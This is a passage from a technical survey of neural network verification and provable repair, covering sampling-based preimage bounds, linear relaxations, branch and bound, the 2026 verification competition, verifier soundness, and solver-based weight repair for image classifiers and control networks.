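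Marzari and colleagues build their method ε-ProVe on this bound. It samples points in a box and labels the box safe or unsafe if all the points give the same result. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, until the boxes reach a minimum side length ε. Testing many boxes gives more chances for a misleading sample, so each box needs more points. For 10,000 boxes with an overall confidence of 99.9%, the formula gives about 3,220 points per box, and the experiments used 3,500.

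The tested network with the most inputs has 22 and steers a robot. In about a minute, ε-ProVe found 545 safe boxes that covered 64.7% of its input set. The true safe share, estimated from a million random samples, was 67.6%.

The theoretical guarantee on coverage is much weaker than this result. If boxes with sides of at least kε can fill the safe set exactly, ε-ProVe finds at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of its volume, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10, that is 33% with five inputs and 0.7% with 22. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it is a fraction of about 10^−298.

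Halving can also produce thousands of small boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, reduce their number with RF-ProVe, which learns where to cut. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network and trains many small decision trees on them. Each tree divides the input set into boxes by asking whether single inputs are above or below some value. RF-ProVe collects the boxes that seem to lie entirely in the preimage, tests them with new samples and discards any that fail. The most difficult control task in their comparison had a target coverage of 90%:

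| Method | Pieces | Estimated coverage | Wrongly included | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

Without the second round of sampling, 3.4% of the volume that RF-ProVe returned on this task was wrong.

RF-ProVe's formal guarantees are weaker than the table suggests. The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so if the program tested a thousand boxes that were all just below the required purity, about one would pass. RF-ProVe also accepts a box without new samples if enough of the training points already lie in it. The confidence formula doesn't strictly cover this case, because the tree chose the box to fit those same points. The theorem on coverage would require more than 46 billion training points for a network with five inputs at the tree depth used in the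 experiments, so it doesn't guarantee the coverage figures, which were measured on test samples.

Marzari and colleagues tested RF-ProVe on synthetic problems with up to 30 inputs, where coverage stayed above 75%. They left out images because they consider boxes of pixel values less meaningful for safety analysis, and because the other methods already struggled with the control task. RF-ProVe's trees would also be a poor fit for images. At most five splits define each box, so a box restricts at most five inputs and leaves at least 3,067 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values free. RF-ProVe could find an unsafe box only if those five values nearly determined the label.

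### Small volumes and deliberate attacks

A box that passes a sampling test may still be up to 0.5% unsafe. In an image's input space, an attacker can exploit a far smaller unsafe share.

Consider a classifier with 3,072 inputs, each of which may change by an amount between −1 and 1, measured in units of the permitted radius. Suppose that each change has a weight of +1 or −1, and that the label becomes wrong when the weighted sum of the changes exceeds 320. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out. The sum has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √(3,072/3) = 32, so the threshold is ten standard deviations away. The unsafe share of the box is at most

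exp(−320² / (2 × 32²)) = exp(−50) ≈ 2 × 10^−22

At a billion samples per second, a program would need more than 160,000 years on average to find one violation. An attacker who knows the weights can give every change the same sign as its weight, so nothing cancels. Changing each value by 10.5% of the permitted amount then takes the sum past 320.

Trained networks are linear within each region, though not over a whole box, and within a region the gradient gives the direction to follow. An attack can therefore quickly find violations that random sampling would almost never hit. Taking more samples does not solve the problem, because lowering the 0.5% to one in a million takes about 6.9 million samples per box and would still miss the violations in the example.

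Volume is more useful for accidental faults such as random noise or dirt, as long as the samples follow a realistic distribution. Björklund and colleagues let users weight the inputs for this purpose, for example by giving less weight to patches that are brighter than the rest of a dark photograph.

### Approximate domains in a repair loop

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses unsafe regions like those of RF-ProVe to retrain networks, but the networks are safety certificates for control systems, not image classifiers. A certificate marks a set of states, and it is valid if every marked state is safe and the controller never leaves the marked set. A violation is a marked state that is unsafe or leads to an unmarked one.

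The program uses decision trees to find regions that probably contain violations, draws states from these regions and checks each one exactly. It then trains the certificate on the confirmed violations. When it has found no new violations for a set number of rounds, it calls a complete verifier, which either proves the certificate valid or returns a counterexample for further training. Because the proof comes from the verifier, errors in the approximate regions cannot weaken it.

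Clement and colleagues compared this loop with one that searches for violations with gradient-based attacks, which tend to find isolated points close to where they start. Training on the regions shortened the time to certification on every benchmark and generally gave larger certified sets. The proof still relies on a neural network that approximates the system's motion, so it holds for the real system only if the approximation is accurate.

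The image classifier studies described above used their approximations to measure, attack or explain networks, and none reported repairing one. Yang and colleagues say in their conclusion that their approach improved the robustness of image classifiers, but their robustness experiment only compares networks already trained with other defence methods.

A 6 by 6 patch fits into a 32 by 32 image in 729 positions. PREMAP2 averages 204 seconds per patch on the convolutional traffic-sign network, so such a loop would take about 41 hours to analyse every position in one image for one round of training. About 30% of the runs would reach less than 90% coverage, and a proof of safety requires 100%.

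## How large an image classifier can be verified without computing the unsafe domain?

A repair loop can run without the unsafe domain, using only a verifier that either proves the property or returns one input that violates it. Training then corrects the network on that input, and the verifier checks the new network. The final proof covers every input in the set, as an exact reachability analysis would, but a single counterexample provides much less information for training than a full list of unsafe sets.

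Verifiers check local robustness using the margin, which is the correct label's score minus a rival label's score. Most first run an attack, which follows the gradient in search of an image with a margin of zero or below. If the attack fails, the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin for each rival, and the property holds if all these bounds are positive. Otherwise, the image stays undecided until the verifier finds tighter bounds.

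### Interval bounds, linear relaxations and star sets

The two-input network used earlier to explain exact repair computes y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), which has a true maximum of 2. Interval bounds treat each quantity separately. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 2, and the upper bound on y is 4. But y could reach 4 only if x₂ were 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second, which is impossible.

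A linear relaxation avoids this contradiction by bounding each unit's output between two straight lines, like the filter that discards safe sets early in exact repair. If a unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u·(z − l) / (u − l), as in that filter, and the lower line can be α·z for any α between 0 and 1.

In back-substitution, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit with one of its lines, writes the sums in terms of the previous layer, and continues until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. In the example, this gives the same upper bound as the filter, y ≤ x₁ + 2. The x₂ terms cancel, which lowers the maximum from 4 to 3. The remaining error comes from the upper lines. At the input (1, 0), each unit outputs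 1, but its upper line gives 1.5.

The verifier needs l and u for every unit before it can draw the lines, so it repeats the procedure for each hidden layer. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026, *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*). Since every α gives a valid bound, the verifier can tune the slopes by gradient descent. CROWN is a widely used method of this kind, and α-CROWN is the version with tuned slopes.

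Relaxations also work on networks that have no linear regions. Many recent image classifiers use smooth units such as GELU, which rule out exact analysis with polytopes. For a smooth unit f, Kern and colleagues fix a slope m and shift the line m·x up by the largest value of f(x) − m·x. The shifted line is never below f, so the program can change the slope freely without losing soundness. With this method, they verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier tools.

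Approximate star sets are somewhat more precise than back-substitution. Tran and colleagues introduce a new variable for each uncertain unit and require it to be at least 0, at least z and no higher than the upper line. These three inequalities form a triangle, whereas back-substitution can use only one lower line. Linear programs then find the bounds. For the two-input network, the triangles give a range of 0 to 3, so the lower end is exact but the upper end is no better than before. The difference can be large in practice. In one test on 100 MNIST digits, the brightest pixels, 25 per image on average, could take a narrow range of nearly black values. On a medium-sized network, approximate star sets proved 88 images robust, compared with 38 for a back-substitution method.

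The same paper's runs on VGG16 and VGG19 showed in 2020 that a relaxation could analyze a classifier of full-size photographs. For 20 photographs of bell peppers, the approximate star sets proved between 85% and 100% of the input sets robust, depending on the network and the strength of the attack. The back-substitution method proved the same shares, because the input sets (the short line segments described earlier) were so small that precision hardly mattered. Even if the attack had turned a black pixel white, a segment would have changed that pixel by only about 0.00005 of a grey level.

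### Why the bounds loosen

Larger perturbations loosen a relaxation in two ways. First, the error at each uncertain unit grows. At z = 0, the upper line lies −l·u / (u − l) above the unit's true output. For a sum between −r and r, this error is r/2, so it doubles when the range doubles. Second, more units become uncertain. A unit whose sum is 3 for the original photograph stays on and exactly linear until the perturbation is large enough to bring the sum below zero.

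In deeper networks, the errors compound. Suppose each layer turns two values a and b into a + b and a − b. Two layers produce 2a and 2b, so ten layers multiply each input by 32, but interval bounds double in every layer and reach 1,024 times the input range. Back-substitution is exact here because the example is linear. In a real network, each uncertain ReLU adds an error, which widens the ranges in later layers and makes their lines less accurate.

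In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured how quickly bounds loosen with depth when a verifier uses interval bounds for some of the inner layers. On MNIST networks, the final lower bound was the same as with full back-substitution for a network labelled as two layers deep, up to 5.6 lower for one with four layers, and up to 792 lower for one with six.

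Choosing better lines helps only up to a point. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) computed the tightest bounds that any method can achieve by relaxing each ReLU separately. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier and proved that it also applies to methods based on the dual problem, a common way to compute such bounds faster. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

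The table shows their results for an ordinary MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact solver had an hour per image and did not always finish, so the true share of vulnerable images lies between the first two percentages.

| Perturbation (share of pixel range) | Proved vulnerable | Not proved robust by exact solver | Not proved robust by best single-unit relaxation | Not proved robust by fast relaxation |
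|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| 0.05 | 53.37% | 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |

At a perturbation of 0.02, about five grey levels, the best relaxation fails on at least 13% of robust images. Its extra computation improves on the fast method by less than nine percentage points. Salman and colleagues also estimated the smallest perturbation that changes the label. On CIFAR-10, the provable limit was 1.5 to 2 times smaller than the smallest perturbation an attack found.

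The barrier matters much less if the network was trained to be easy to verify. For a network of the same size trained to have tight bounds, the exact share of vulnerable images at a perturbation of 0.1 was 14.45%, and the best relaxation could not prove 17.24% of images robust. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it can be verified.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound overcomes the barrier by splitting the problem on one unit at a time, as PREMAP does, so that the unit is exactly linear in each case. Suppose that a property requires y ≤ 2.5 in the two-input network. The relaxation only shows that y ≤ 3, so the verifier splits on the first unit and then, where necessary, on the second:

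| Case | Linear upper bound on y | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2 | 3 |
| h₁ off | x₁/2 − x₂/2 + 1 | 2 |
| h₁ on | 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1 | 3 |
| h₁ on, h₂ on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

The bound settles the case "h₁ off", so the verifier never has to split it. The proof therefore needs only three cases, while exact reachability analysis would visit all four linear regions. In a large network, a good bound early in the search can let the verifier skip an enormous number of regions.

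The number of cases can still double with every unit, but in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the search trees for five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had sizes between 163 and 2,535, far below the theoretical maximum. Ren and colleagues noticed that the bounds almost always improve from one split to the next, so their program fixes several units at once and, if that settles the case, searches backwards for the earliest split that would have been enough. This reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

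A verifier can also split the input box. Cutting the square at x₁ = 0 gives an upper limit of 1.33 for the left half and 2.67 for the right half. Cutting the right half again at x₂ = 0 lowers its limit to 2.5, which is just enough. But repeated halving never proves y ≤ 2, although that property is also true. A box with side s at the corner (1, 1) always has a limit of 2 + s/2, because the border between two linear regions runs diagonally through it. Splitting on units, by contrast, always terminates because a network has finitely many units.

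Input splitting suits control networks with a few inputs. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, cutting each of the 3,072 inputs once would create 2^3,072 boxes, so verifiers for image classifiers split on hidden units instead. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adds a Lagrange multiplier for each split, as INVPROP does for the output condition. It can then bound thousands of cases together on a GPU without solving a linear program for each.

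### Constraints on several units

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each unit separately. In the two-input network, separate lines allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 3, although the sum never exceeds 2 for any input. Adding the inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 would let the verifier find the true maximum without splitting. The verifier can obtain this inequality by bounding the sum in each of the four on-off combinations and keeping the largest result. Later calculations can reuse it without considering the combinations again.

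Computing such inequalities for every group of units takes too long. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore choose only two or three units, using a score that estimates where the separate lines lose the most precision. In each of two families of inequalities, two units give 4 combinations to compute, three give 20 and four give 72.

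The verifier Marabou solved 202 of 344 robustness problems on its own and 301 with the partial method, with a limit of almost four hours per problem. It solved only 94 with the full method, which computes joint inequalities throughout the network. On a network with eight layers of 100 units, the partial method solved 98 of 100 problems, the original verifier solved 33, and the full method solved none. These results support computing joint inequalities selectively, but all the networks were fully connected MNIST classifiers, much smaller than the convolutional ones in current benchmarks.

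Cutting planes are constraints that a verifier can derive from cases it has already settled and apply to those still open. Let sᵢ be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. If the verifier has proved that no violation occurs with unit 1 on and unit 2 off, every remaining violation must satisfy s₁ ≤ s₂. The verifier can add this inequality to all the open cases to avoid repeating the same work elsewhere in the search tree. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, α,β-CROWN derives such constraints from its search tree, which tightens the bounds and reduces the number of splits.

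### Image classifiers in the 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers every year on cloud machines of equal cost. In the latest results, which the organisers presented in July 2026, α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The runner-up was Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

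Four of the benchmarks show the range of image classifiers:

| Network | Input values | Weights | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 |
| VGG16, full-size photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 |

The first three allow 100 seconds per problem, and the 18 VGG16 problems have six hours in total. The VGG16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image, so they test verifiers on a network of that size but don't measure its general robustness. The transformers are far smaller than those in practical use because their attention layers are hard to bound. Their perturbation is 1/255, or one grey level in either direction.

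These benchmarks are also deliberately difficult. For the transformers and residual networks, the proposers removed images that a plain linear relaxation could already verify. Another benchmark is a better measure of what verification achieves. For it, Kaulen trained six convolutional networks to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, the share of images with a counterexample is the share correctly classified minus the proved and undecided shares.

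| Images and perturbation | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 10.92% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 10.76% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 20.36% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 21.82% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 11.04% | 2.36% |
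| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 9.53% | 4.01% |

For small photographs and networks trained with verification in mind, the verifier returns a definite result for 86% to 99% of images. Every value in the image can vary, whereas exact analysis handled sets in which only one pixel varies. However, the perturbations are small, and the networks are much less accurate than ordinary classifiers.

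The undecided images also make it unclear which network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, 60.28% against 66.04%, but if all its undecided images were robust, it would reach 74.61%, above the narrower network's maximum of 72.62%. More images are undecided at 2/255 than at 8/255, probably because training against larger perturbations makes a network easier to verify, though considerably less accurate.

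For a repair loop, an undecided image is worse than an unsafe one because it provides neither a proof nor a counterexample to train on. Undecided images also take the most time, and the 2,994 undecided problems in this experiment took about 35 days of computing. If a repair covered all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at 2/255 and the narrower network left the same share undecided, the undecided images alone would take 38 days per round on one machine.

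Properties that describe real changes to a scene can be even more restrictive. The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movements in a room, which are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. It converts each movement into a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, which gives 5,376 varying inputs.

### Verification on several GPUs

Because the weights and bounds of a large network must fit in a GPU's memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried dividing the work between two GPUs. Their first method splits both the weights and the bound calculations. For a very wide network, it cut the memory used on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but it relies on interval bounds for some inner layers and caused the loss of precision described above.

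Their second method divides the weights only for storage and reassembles each layer when the verifier needs it. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide, fully connected networks but hardly changed on image classifiers. For the larger CIFAR-100 network from the competition, it rose slightly, from 4,611 to 4,642 megabytes per GPU.

The weights of this network take only about 95 megabytes, but the adjustable slopes of its linear relaxations take more than four gigabytes. A verifier can store a separate slope for every unit, rival label and open case. VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLU units and 999 rival labels per photograph, so a full set of slopes for one case would take about 54 gigabytes at four bytes each. The largest GPU in the competition had 24 gigabytes of memory. A verifier can process the labels in smaller groups, but this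 takes longer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among the GPUs. They have not yet done this, and they tested no more than two GPUs.

### Errors in verifiers and in arithmetic

In a repair loop, a false counterexample does little harm because running the network on it reveals the mistake, but a false proof ends the loop with an unsafe network. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect verdict and awards 10 for a correct one. On most problems, however, the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks make some false proofs easier to detect. One translates 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and the other contains networks with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks.

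Verifiers' results can be wrong. A late bug in Agate, a new verifier, made it return invalid counterexamples. Another entrant, SobolBox, declares a property true if the most extreme outputs it finds satisfy the property. Its developer acknowledges that these verdicts are unsound, since a worse output may exist. A verifier can also prove the wrong property if it parses the property file incorrectly. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's old file format had no precise grammar, so each tool used its own parser and accepted a slightly different syntax. The 2026 version has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers.

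Rounding is a more basic problem, because the mathematics behind these proofs assumes exact real numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) equals 1, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines that add its terms in different orders. A verifier can protect its bounds from its own rounding errors by always rounding them outwards. The third-placed tool, PyRAT, offers floating-point soundness on ordinary processors. A proof that covers the deployed classifier must also allow for the classifier's own rounding.

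Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory verdicts could both count as correct. In the two-input network, for instance, y ≤ 2 is true, but stretching the input limits by 0.0001 allows an output of 2.0002. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If its output misses the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns full points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues note that even this check depends on how one particular program rounds.

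Researchers have also begun to check whether verifiers themselves are correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine in the VERAPAK Neural Network Verifier*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) examined the part of a verifier that divides input boxes into smaller ones. If this part missed a piece of a box, the verifier could declare the box safe without checking all of it. If it kept halving a box on the border between safe and unsafe inputs, it might never stop. The researchers proved that a model of the procedure divides boxes correctly and terminates. The model uses exact numbers, but the actual program rounds, which could leave a thin gap at the edge of a box. They therefore tested the program on many generated boxes to look for differences from the model. The proof also assumes that the external tool that judges each box is correct.

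Davis and colleagues describe another approach, in which a verifier produces a certificate for each proof and a separate, verified program checks it. Such a checker exists for Marabou. It protects against mistakes in Marabou's search without requiring anyone to prove the whole verifier correct.

Repair makes rounding errors more likely to matter, because training often stops as soon as the network satisfies the property. In the earlier repair of the two-input network, the highest output ended exactly at the limit of 1, so even a tiny rounding error could change the verdict. A safer repair loop would aim for a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.999, to leave a margin larger than any rounding error in the verifier or the deployed network.

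## Can a solver find repaired weights with a guarantee?

A repair loop changes the weights by training and then needs a verifier to prove that the new network is safe. A solver can instead take the requirement as constraints on the weights and compute weights that satisfy them, so the repair needs no separate proof. This problem is NP-hard even if the repair may change only one layer, because any change can switch units on or off. Researchers therefore fix the activation pattern (which units are on) in advance. The outputs are then linear functions of the weights in any one layer, and a linear program can find the smallest change that meets the requirement.

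### One image and two classes

Take a classifier with two input values and one hidden unit per class, whose output serves as the score:

cat score = max(0, 1·x₁ + 0·x₂)

dog score = max(0, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂)

A picture of a cat has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so the scores are 2 and 3 and the network wrongly answers "dog". The repair adds δ₁ and δ₂ to the cat weights and δ₃ and δ₄ to the dog weights. Both units are on for this picture, and as long as they stay on, the max has no effect. The program needs three constraints:

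| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0 | The cat unit stays on |
| 3 + 2δ₃ + δ₄ ≥ 0 | The dog unit stays on |
| 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 2δ₃ − δ₄ ≥ 1.2 | "Cat" wins by at least 0.2 |

The best solution depends on how one measures the change. If the solver minimises the sum of the absolute changes, it can put everything into one influential weight, with δ₁ = 0.6. If it minimises the largest single change, it moves all four weights by 0.2, and the scores become 2.6 and 2.4. (Absolute values are not linear, but the solver can minimise an extra variable t that must be at least δ and at least −δ.)

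Each additional class adds an inequality, and each additional image adds its own set of inequalities. A unit that is off contributes nothing to the score, and its weighted input sum must stay at or below zero. The repair cannot change the weights of two successive layers at once, because the scores would then contain products of unknown weights.

Holding the pattern fixed can rule out better repairs. Suppose the cat score also includes ten times the output of a third unit, whose sum for this picture is −0.1. Adding 0.11 to that unit's first weight, a much smaller change than 0.6, would raise its sum to 0.12 and the cat score by 1.2. The program cannot find this repair because it keeps the unit off.

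### Two copies of the network

Sotoudeh and Thakur remove the constraints on the units by using two copies of the network. In their method, PRDNN, the first copy (the activation channel) keeps the original weights and determines which units are on for each input. The second copy (the value channel) computes the output with the repaired weights but uses the first copy's on-off pattern, so the repair cannot move the linear regions.

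However, changing only the value channel can make the output jump at the border between two regions. In the three-unit network, changing the third unit's weight from 1 to 2 moved the border from x = 1 to x = 0.5. Making that change only in the value channel keeps the border at x = 1, but the output jumps there from −1 to 0.

To repair a whole polytope, PRDNN computes the linear regions that the polytope meets and lists their corners. Since the network is linear in each region, it is enough to correct the outputs at the corners. Suppose the three-unit network must output at least −0.7 for every x from 0 to 2. PRDNN lists x = 0, x = 1 and x = 2, with x = 1 included twice, once for each region. The smallest repair lowers the second unit's weight from 1 to 0.7.

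PRDNN guarantees that the result is correct on every listed point or polytope and that no smaller change to the chosen layer of the value channel would achieve this. If the program has no solution, no such repair of the layer exists. For single points, the theory also covers smooth units such as tanh, which PRDNN replaces with their tangent at the old sum in the value channel.

The largest network that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired was SqueezeNet, which they cut down to nine classes. They used 752 photographs from a collection of images that classifiers often get wrong, of which SqueezeNet labelled 18.6% correctly. PRDNN found repairs in seven of ten layers, proved that two layers had none, and ran out of time on one. Repairing the best layer took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, from 93.6%. Fine-tuning took over an hour and lowered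 it by 13 to 15 points. The 5.3 figure slightly understates the loss, because they used the same 500 or so photographs to choose the best layer and to measure the loss.

One hundred lines from clean to fogged digits produced 16,024 corners. Repairing the last layer took 18 seconds, raised accuracy on other fogged digits from 19.5% to 65.5%, and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings reached 79.5% on fogged digits and lost 3.2 points on clean ones, but gave no guarantee about the lines. With a different learning rate, fine-tuning lost 31 points on clean digits.

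PRDNN can handle only one- and two-dimensional regions, because listing the linear regions takes too long in higher dimensions. For ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten flat slices through the five-dimensional input set of the eighth property in 21 seconds. That property allows either of two advisories, but a linear program cannot express "or", so at each corner of a linear region they required whichever of the two the old network scored better. This is safe only if all corners of a linear region are assigned the same advisory. Suppose the lowest score wins, one corner has scores of 0, 10 and 1, and another has 10, 0 and 1. Halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 1, so the third advisory, which is forbidden, wins.

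### Repair within the original architecture

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) introduces APRNN, a method that does not need the second copy. It constrains each unit to stay on or off, as in the cat example, so the result is an ordinary network of the same size. It changes the weights of one layer and the biases (the added constants) of that layer and all later ones, so no unknowns are multiplied together. A failure is less conclusive than with PRDNN, because a different activation pattern might still have allowed a repair.

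APRNN repaired two classifiers of full-size photographs, ResNet152 with 60.2 million weights and VGG19 with 143.7 million. In each case, it changed a layer near the end so that the network correctly classified 50 photographs it had got wrong. The repairs took 49 minutes for ResNet152 and 61 minutes for VGG19, and accuracy on 50,000 ordinary photographs fell by 1.33 and 0.72 percentage points respectively. PRDNN ran out of memory on both networks.

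APRNN reduces accuracy much more in networks with smooth units. Hardswish is exactly linear only below −3 and above 3, so APRNN has to push every unit's sum into one of those ranges. Repairing 100 fogged digits in a small network lowered accuracy on clean digits by 25 points with Hardswish and 42 points with GELU.

APRNN also repairs polytopes, which the user describes by their corners. Correcting the corners alone is not enough. In the three-unit network, the weight of 1.2 that corrected a single counterexample also gives allowed outputs at x = 0 and x = 2, but leaves an interval of unsafe inputs between them.

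APRNN therefore first adjusts the weights until all corners have the same activation pattern. The whole polytope then lies in one linear region, so correcting its corners is enough. In the three-unit network, raising the third unit's bias from −1 to 0 keeps that unit on from x = 0 to x = 2, and the output is then 0 on the entire interval. This is safe, but it removes the bend that the earlier repair with a weight of 1.4 preserved.

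Dividing a polytope into smaller ones makes this restriction less severe, because each piece can have its own pattern. Tao and colleagues took one ACAS Xu network, N29, and divided the input boxes of all five properties that apply to it into 27,600 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles. APRNN repaired the network in 102 seconds, and the repaired network provably satisfied all five properties. The exact method of Yang and colleagues had taken about an hour on this network, though on a different computer. For networks with five inputs, a solver can therefore give the full region-wise guarantee without computing the unsafe domain.

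### Patches for single regions

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) introduces REASSURE, which keeps changes local by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a small patch network for each faulty linear region. Each patch combines a linear correction with a support function that equals 1 inside the region and falls steeply to 0 outside it.

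In the two-input network used to explain exact repair, the output is 2x₁ in the region where both units are on, and it must not exceed 1. Adding −x₁ there lowers the largest output from 2 to 1. The two neighbouring regions are also partly unsafe and need their own corrections, −(x₁ + x₂)/2 and −(x₁ − x₂)/2. Together, the three patches have the same effect as the earlier repair, which halved two weights.

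For a single requirement with a convex set of allowed outputs, REASSURE guarantees correct outputs throughout each patched region and does not change regions that do not touch it. If the support function is steep enough, neighbouring regions that were correct also stay correct. On a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs, REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions in 2.5 seconds, and all 79 correct regions that Fu and Li checked stayed correct.

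In a test on handwritten digits, repairing 100 mislabelled images raised accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. These images were among the 10,000 test images, so they account for the entire gain. Tao and colleagues likewise measured no improvement on other fogged digits. Linear regions in a 784-pixel input space are apparently so small that the next faulty image lies in a different one.

The largest classifier that Fu and Li repaired was a version of AlexNet with about 60 million weights and ten classes. They attached the patches to a late hidden layer, which keeps the patches small but no longer guarantees that they affect only images close to the repaired ones. After they repaired the network on 50 photographs, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

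Patches also make a network larger and slower. In a digit classifier with 89,610 weights, each patched region adds 164,851 more. When Tao and colleagues patched 500 regions of a somewhat deeper classifier, it grew from 150,210 to 318 million weights, and the patched classifier took a minute to label one image. Even when only one CIFAR-10 pixel varies, the input set can intersect millions of regions, so patching every faulty region is impractical for image classifiers.

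### The last layer of a vision transformer

If a repair changes only the last layer, no later unit can switch, so the activation pattern doesn't matter and the rest of the network can be of any type. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, applies this to classifiers that cut an image into small squares and process them with attention layers. Such a network turns each image into p features, and a final linear layer converts these into n scores.

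For a layer with p input features and n labels, the standard program has a variable for every weight and bias, or (p + 1)·n variables, and about n inequalities per image. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has 768 features and 1,000 labels, which makes 769,000 variables. The new method, PRoViT, changes only the weights of labels that occur among the images to repair. For each image, it requires the correct label to score higher than the other labels in this group, and higher than the old network scored any label. The second condition ensures that the correct label also beats the labels whose weights stay the same.

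For 700 images with 14 different labels, this reduces the program to 10,766 variables. The standard program took 28,115 seconds (almost eight hours), and PRoViT took 261 seconds. With more images the standard program ran out of memory, while PRoViT repaired 2,000 in 24 minutes and lost 0.12 points of accuracy. The largest transformer, ViT-L/32, has about 300 million weights. PRoViT repaired it on 10,000 images with 20 labels in 52 minutes and lost 0.02 points.

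Nawas and colleagues made the 10,000 images from only 100 photographs, by adding fog, frost, snow or brightness at five strengths and rotating the results. The repair raised accuracy on similarly damaged photographs of the same 20 labels by 32 points. The researchers measured the loss of accuracy only on clean photographs, so neither test covers damaged photographs of the other 980 labels. The repair raises the scores of the 20 labels on such images, so the network might now give one of those labels to some images it used to label correctly.

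The solver's running time increases quickly with the number of labels. Repairing ViT-L/32 with 400 labels and five images per label took 42 hours on a larger computer. Fine-tuning the last layer until the model classified every listed image correctly took 53 seconds, but it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, compared with 0.12 points for the solver.

Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits transformers but not convolutional networks. Their results support this for ResNet152, which lost between 11 and 21 points with the linear program. But VGG19 lost less than two points, so the contrast is not as general as they suggest. They have no theory for why the architectures differ.

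### Programs without a solution

Sometimes no weights for the chosen layer can meet every requirement. Suppose a last-layer repair must label two images "cat" and a third "dog", and the third image's features lie exactly halfway between those of the other two. The cat score minus the dog score is linear in the features, so if it is positive for the first two images, it is also positive for the third. No last-layer weights give all three labels, so the repair would have to change the features by editing an earlier layer.

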